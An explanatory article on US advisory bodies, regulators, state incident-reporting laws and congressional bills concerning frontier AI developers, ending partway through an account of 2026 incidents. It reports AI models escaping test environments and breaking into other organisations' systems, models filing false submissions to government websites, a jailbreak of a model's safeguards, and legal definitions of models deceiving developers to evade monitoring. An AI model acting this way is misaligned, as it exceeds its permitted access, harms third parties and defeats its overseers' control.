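# Government advisory bodies and the oversight of frontier AI developers

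## Kinds of government body that deal with frontier AI developers

Government advisory bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) are councils, committees and task forces that advise officials on the technology and the companies that build it. They can question a company, publish what they learn and recommend action, but they cannot order the company to do anything or fine it for refusing. In the United States, where Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, such bodies handle much of the federal government's contact with the industry. They work alongside agencies whose legal powers over business long predate AI.

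Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and operate other programs. The usual American examples of frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

An incident is an event in which a model, or a failure of its safeguards, causes harm, an unauthorised action or a serious risk of either. For example, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

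Oversight means monitoring what a developer does and getting problems corrected. Officials can attempt it with advice, which the recipient may ignore without legal consequence, or with formal power, which is legal authority to compel information, inspect, restrict, block or penalise. A company can normally challenge the use of formal power in court. Informal pressure falls between the two. It is an attempt to change a company's conduct without using a legal power, for example by telephoning its chief executive to ask for a delay or by criticising the company in public.

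### Four kinds of body

An outside advisory council brings in people who do not work for the government. The American example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Zeitzer (2026) notes in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* that every president since Franklin D. Roosevelt has had some committee of this sort.

A coordinating task force consists of serving officials who try to align the work of their agencies. The White House has had one for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

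A technical evaluator employs specialists who test models, but only with the developer's agreement. Two examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed CAISSI in 2026.

A regulator acts under a statute and can demand documents or take a company to court. For American AI companies, the regulator has mostly been the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The Washington Post described the FTC as the government's de facto technology regulator for decades, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ δημιουργεί τη «Super Intelligence Force»*.

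| Kind of body | Who sits on it | Whom it reports to | What it can compel | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory council (PCAST) | Up to 24 people, nearly all from outside the federal government | The president | Nothing from companies; federal agencies must supply information on request, within the law | Its founding order sets no duty to publish advice; the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 has general rules on open meetings and records |
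| Coordinating task force (Super Intelligence Force) | Senior serving officials, plus a few outside participants | The president and the White House chief of staff | Nothing as a group; members keep the powers of their own posts | No public duty announced; its report goes to the president |
| Technical evaluator (CAISI, UK AI Security Institute) | Government scientists and engineers | The US Commerce Department; the UK science and technology department | Nothing; the developer has to agree to a test | No general duty; what comes out depends partly on agreements with developers |
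| Regulator (the FTC) | Commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with a legal staff | Congress sets its powers and budget; the president picks the chair | Documents and testimony; changes of conduct, through orders and lawsuits | Formal complaints, orders and rules; investigations mostly stay confidential |

Evaluators are the easiest of these bodies to mistake for regulators, because they may examine a model before its public release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes that system as voluntary, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the work on frontier models to the Treasury,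 the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with a deadline of 60 days. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months and gave no public reason.

### How PCAST is constituted

Trump created the present PCAST by Executive Order 14177 on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress and can be cancelled by a later president. Order 14177 cancelled the order that Joe Biden's council had worked under.

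The order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), caps the council at 24 members. The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto hold two of the seats and co-chair the council. The president appoints the other members from outside the federal government, except that the government's chief technology officer may also hold a seat. Members receive travel expenses but no pay, and the Energy Department covers the council's costs and staff support.

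PCAST's co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Sacks was the special adviser for AI and crypto (the "AI czar" in the press) when the White House announced the council's first members on 25 March 2026. A day later, he said that his time as czar was over because a special government employee may work only 130 days in a year, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He remained co-chair, although the 2025 order ties that position to the job he had left.

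The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) listed the first 13 members, with more to follow. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and the investor Marc Andreessen. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist on the list, the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives; the other industry members ran research divisions or were chief technology officers.

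The council that advises the president on AI now consists largely of people who run or finance technology companies, which critics call a conflict of interest. The council therefore has close knowledge of chips, data centres and the business of AI, but rather less independent scientific expertise with which to check what a developer tells it.

PCAST advises the president on science, technology, education and innovation, and responds to requests from the president or its co-chairs. It may set up subcommittees and technical groups, and the co-chairs may request security clearances so that members can advise on classified matters. The council also gathers "information and ideas" from companies, universities, state governments and others.

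The order requires only federal agencies to hand over information. If PCAST wanted a developer's internal incident log, it could ask the company, which could refuse. The co-chairs could also ask an agency that already had a copy, and the agency would have to provide it to the extent the law allowed. If the company refused and no agency had a copy, the council would have no further recourse. R&D World's *A science council without scientists* similarly says that PCAST has no formal authority to decide anything, though its members gain access to the people who do.

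The council's original term was two years, to January 2027. Another executive order, dated 29 September 2025, continued the council, according to an editors' note in the Federal Register (2025).

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. Five days earlier, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short set of voluntary safety commitments. They promised four layers of checks on their models: internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

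Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The task force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

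The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sacks take part from outside.

The White House released little detail at the outset, so most of what is publicly known about the charter comes from the Journal, which quoted it before the task force had formally adopted it. Under the charter, the task force is to plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. It is also to recommend improvements in the government's capacity to respond "under existing authorities", meaning laws already in force. According to Hindustan Times'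 *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force will also consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Such a duty would go further than existing law, and the task force can only recommend it.

The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that started a 120-day window for the task force's report, so the report should be due around 12 February 2027. The charter allows for an extension or a transfer of the work to a government agency.

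At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a PCAST study of AI risk covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The officials' task force will therefore rely on the outside council for at least part of its analysis. Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST, also takes part in the task force.

### Advisers who hold powers elsewhere

The Super Intelligence Force could be classed as purely advisory. Trump's announcement did not indicate that it had any authority or oversight duties, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the material then available that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. The White House's account of the October meeting, reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

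The difficulty is that the task force's leaders have other jobs, some of which carry formal power over the same companies. The clearest case is Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. The FTC recently opened a broad investigation into the safety of systems developed by Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which signed the Accord. If the task force asks a developer for early warning whenever users break through a model's safeguards, no law requires the developer to answer. But the developer's lawyers will know that the FTC can demand the same records by subpoena.

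The other leaders have less direct leverage, and the amount varies widely. Michael is chief technology officer of a department that buys a great deal of technology. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that, according to Reporter.gr, had sought a larger role in evaluating AI models because of the cyberattacks the newest ones make possible. Kupor's agency manages the federal workforce and has no regulatory authority over AI companies. Kupor's influence comes more from having been a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

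The task force does not gain regulatory power from the powers of its members. The FTC can use its authority only for the purposes in its own statutes and by its own procedures, and a company can contest a demand in court. It therefore matters what capacity an official is acting in on a given occasion, and under what law. This may not be obvious to the company, and it could become less clear under the task force's plans, which include a coordination committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that would bring in the FTC and the Justice Department.

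CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the task force met the six signatories on 3 December 2026 and settled dates for carrying out the Accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines closely resemble a regulator's compliance timetable, but the Accord creates no legal requirement that anyone could enforce if a company missed one.

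Democrats in Congress have made roughly this criticism of the task force. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her point about durability seems right whatever one thinks of the policy, because the task force exists only as long as the president wants it to, and its influence with companies depends on who holds which post.

### What became of earlier American bodies

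Two earlier bodies advised the federal government specifically on AI. The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was set up under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport, and its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The board ended after President Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees that week.

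Those cuts were part of the administration's much broader dismissal of outside experts who advised federal agencies on research. Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that it had dismissed hundreds of them by August 2026.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) had a firmer legal basis, because Congress created it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. As the new administration arrived, NAIAC drafted a report for it with proposals in ten areas, including schools and law enforcement. One proposal was to increase funding for the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. NAIAC's members also asked to meet the administration's AI officials and hoped for a "sustained dialogue".

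A president cannot repeal a statute, and in August 2026 *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* still described the committee as an established body. It is unclear whether the committee is still active. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force turned to PCAST for outside advice on AI risk.

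## Legal powers over frontier developers in the United States

A developer that ignores an advisory body may still face action from other parts of the government. The federal powers that bind AI companies come mainly from laws on consumer protection, trade and military procurement. California and New York have added reporting duties specific to frontier models. These laws let officials obtain a good deal of information from developers but give them much less authority to test models. No federal agency has a general power to stop an American company from releasing a model to the American public.

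### Demanding information

The FTC has the broadest power to obtain a developer's records. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. When the FTC has reason to believe a company holds material relevant to a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or sworn testimony.

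The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October 2026. It wants their records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and will subpoena other organisations later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and also covers marketing materials, and that the agency intends to question senior executives under oath.

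A company that objects to a demand for records must first petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, normally within 20 days. If the FTC refuses and the company still withholds the records, the agency cannot punish it directly and must ask a federal district court to order compliance. The company can argue in court that the demand exceeds the FTC's authority or seeks irrelevant material, but such arguments seldom succeed. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt*, a demand is enforceable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the demand is reasonably specific and relevant. A company that defies the court's order is in contempt.

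The FTC can also study an industry without suspecting anyone of a violation. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to describe their AI investments and partnerships, and gave them 45 days to answer.

The FTC's power to punish is weaker than its power to investigate. It can seek an order or injunction that changes a company's conduct, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek fines if the company later breaks an existing order or a specific rule.

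Consumer protection law also covers some frontier risks better than others. The FTC could bring a conventional deception case against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have, but when a test model breaks into another company's servers, that is harder to describe as an injury to consumers. However, the FTC has treated careless protection of customers' data as a violation, and it could try to extend that reasoning to such break-ins. Ferguson, its chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in a cybersecurity test that ends in a hack.

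None of these powers creates a standing duty to report. The FTC typically hears of an incident from the press, a complaint or the company, and then asks for the records. President Biden's 2023 executive order went further by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of the largest models to report on their safety tests. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

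### Testing a model before release

No federal statute provides for an agency to test a frontier model over the developer's objection. CAISI has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, added a second voluntary route to testing.

Section 3 of the order first requires agencies to build a classified test of how capable models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", a label that does not by itself require the developer to do anything.

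The section goes on to describe a framework that developers may join. A developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

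The 30-day period therefore comes before a limited release to partners, which may happen some time before the public release. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days. The administration dropped that outline after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. The order gives agencies no new power to impose such requirements, but it does not ban them, although Defense One described the provision as a ban. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. If Commerce can restrict a model under export law, for example, the order does not prevent it from doing so.

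The binding parts of the order apply to the government. Homeland Security must issue directives to protect civilian federal networks, and the Treasury must set up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies can take part in handling software vulnerabilities. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The criminal laws listed in the order apply to developers as they do to anyone else. However, the main one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional or knowing intrusions, and prosecutors would struggle to prove intent or knowledge against a company whose model got out of a test environment by accident.

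The test also measures only cyber capability, so the framework would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon.

### Restricting or excluding a model

Export controls are probably the strongest restriction available at short notice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends a controlled technology abroad or discloses it to a foreign national inside the United States. Commerce can do this on national security or foreign policy grounds, without finding that the company did anything wrong. It can issue a rule for a whole category of technology or, without a prior hearing, notify a single company in writing that a particular product needs a licence.

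The Commerce Department has already used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their cyber capabilities, according to a statement by members of Congress in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. A licence requirement can disrupt a developer's research as well as its foreign sales if it employs foreign researchers. The legal reach of such a requirement is debatable, because most people use frontier models remotely, and Commerce traditionally did not treat remote use of software on an American server as an export of that software.

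Courts have a limited role because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A developer can apply for a licence and appeal a refusal within the department. In court, it would have to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. A wilful violation of the Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Commerce can also impose civil penalties of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

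The Pentagon can use a supply-chain designation to keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 allows this when there is a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert such a system. Senior officials must first recommend the exclusion based on a risk assessment. The department must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and it must notify Congress. If the department withholds its reasons on security grounds, the statute bars the usual challenge to a contract decision.

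A parallel statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, also covers civilian agencies and gives suppliers somewhat more protection. The supplier ordinarily receives notice and has 30 days to respond. If it loses, it has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

A designation does not stop a developer from selling to the public, but it can be costly because other defence contractors may drop the developer's products to protect their own business with the Pentagon. Anthropic has challenged the Pentagon's designation of it in court.

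### Incident reporting in California and New York

State law imposes a standing duty to report incidents, which federal law does not. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the final version set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold and the same definition of an incident. Both laws reserve their heavier duties and their fines for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

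Both statutes define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

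A "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, is any of these:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

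| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
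| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the fine | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Public summary of incidents, without names | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 |

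The California date comes from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and the shorter deadline is one of its main differences from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

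Large developers in both states must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

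Neither state can inspect a model or block its release on safety grounds. New York comes closest to requiring a licence, because from 2027 a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement mostly covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a very small sum for a company of this size. The New York office's authority to write rules, including rules that require more information after an incident, may be more important.

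The first serious test of the California law came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The public learned of the hack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

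The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, concluded that three of the definition's four categories did not apply to the breach. It thought the breach might meet parts of the fourth, which covers deceiving the developer, but was much less sure that it met all of them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of the events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

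### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer with revenue above $500 million is building a large new model in San Francisco and New York. During a test on 1 February 2027, the model is supposed to practise filling in forms on a mock website. Because of a configuration error, it reaches the internet and files 30 false complaints on the real website of a New York housing agency. The agency sends inspectors to the addresses, and they find nothing wrong. On 15 March, an engineer reading old logs discovers what happened.

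The company has no duty to report the event to Cal OES or the New York office. The event involves no stolen weights, injury or catastrophic harm. The model did deceive someone, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. Even if the forms had been benefit claims and the agency had paid them, the theft would have counted only if it was part of a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

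| Possible recipient | Duty on these facts | What could create a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | None | Bodily injury from loss of control of the model; report due by 30 March |
| New York's AI office | None | The same injury; report due by 18 March |
| FTC | None | An existing demand that covers these records |
| NSA and other agencies under Order 14409 | None | Nothing in the order; participation is voluntary |
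| The housing agency | None under these laws | A contract, or a promise in the developer's own safety framework |

In the case in the table's last row, the agency that wasted its inspectors' time has no right under these laws to learn why. If the developer's published framework promised to notify outside organisations that its models affect, failing to notify the agency would break that promise, and the attorney general in either state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer can avoid this penalty by leaving such a promise out of its framework.

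Neither California's law nor New York's sets a deadline for detecting an incident, so the delay has limited effect. Suppose an inspector had been injured on one of the visits and the loss of control counted as the cause. California's 15-day reporting period would still start on 15 March, when the company discovered the incident, and the six weeks before that would not make the report late. New York's reporting period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the attorney general could argue for an earlier date if engineers had seen the logs and failed to act.

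Slow detection is a realistic assumption. KQED reported that Hugging Face found and stopped the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would extend the law, and it closely describes the Hugging Face breach. It would not cover the false complaints, because the model filed them through a public web form and took no confidential information.

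### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give federal officials the direct powers that they now lack, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has the simplest design. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would also have to report incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

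In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January, when pending bills expire. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. It would not cover the housing complaints either.

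The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in cases of "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

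The bill's two main sponsors now disagree about whether it should override stricter state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it to allow stricter state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan may go ahead without the Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

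Senate majority leader John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also considered a power to block the release of unsafe models. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court, and states would lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

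Senator Mark Warner has proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the NSA for testing before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident*. Order 14409 only invites them to do something similar. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban the development of superintelligent AI.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves the prospects for some of these bills. But Trump said in September that existing authorities are adequate, and the Democrats' 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats fall well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. They will immediately gain control of the committees and their subpoena powers. New committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among other targets, and could subpoena a developer's incident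 records without a new law or the president's signature.

### The case for and against binding powers

The argument for binding powers is that developers know far more about their models than officials do, and under a voluntary system they also decide when to share what they know. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants CAISI to develop mandatory reviews for large developers, according to CNA. Under its proposal, only companies that pass would be eligible for government contracts, and the Commerce Department would have an enforcement office. A company that refused review could still sell to other customers, so the proposal would be milder than a licence requirement.

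Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that disclosure laws are enough. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, takes a more favourable view of SB 53. It argues that lawmakers face a dilemma because early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones leave the public exposed, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that officials can verify and use in later laws. The statute supports the claim about disclosure better than the claim about verification. Cal OES receives and reviews reports, but nothing in SB 53 lets it enter a laboratory or demand test data. The report accepts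 that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

Critics of stronger powers worry about misuse and about the effects on safety and experimentation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials would be very unlikely to stop a cyber intrusion quickly with a kill switch law and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects regulation to create a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed to exceed it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours disclosure over approval before release because disclosure leaves room for experiment while the field lacks agreed standards. AEI also considers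 mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The risk of a false baseline is a good objection to detailed technical standards, which quickly go out of date. It has less force against an emergency power, since an order to shut down one dangerous system sets no standard for the others. Misuse is a more serious risk with an emergency power. An official could shut down a company's main product on disputed evidence, and few companies would risk penalties of $20 million a day to keep it running while they waited for a judge. A bill could reduce that risk by requiring a court to confirm the order within days.

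The July breach also lends some support to Thierer's doubt about speed. Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by the time OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so a shutdown order would have come too late to prevent it. An order could still help with a model that was still causing harm, but officials would first have to know about it, so incident reporting is the more urgent reform. It is also less burdensome. The current threshold is hard to defend as a way to limit that burden, since the California report requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies.

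## How government advisers responded to three incidents in 2026

In 2026, the US government responded to three incidents involving frontier models. In June, the Commerce Department imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models over a reported weakness in their safeguards. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had sent false submissions to government websites. Advisers played some part each time, but the government immediately used a formal power only in June, and that power belonged to the commerce secretary, not an adviser.

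### June: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic first gave it only to 12 American technology and finance companies, so that they could repair their own systems before hackers found the same flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, later expanded. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

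Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides then disagreed over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5.

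Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the June dispute. Its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

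Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. The models stayed online past that deadline.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, under export control law, to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

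Lutnick apparently intended this result. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Amodei told him that evening that the rule meant Anthropic could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point". The department had therefore used a rule about foreigners to take the model away from Americans too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because people use such models remotely.

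### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, the co-chair of PCAST, posted a fuller explanation on X on 13 June. His seat on the council gave him no authority over export licences. He wrote that he had spoken to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true.

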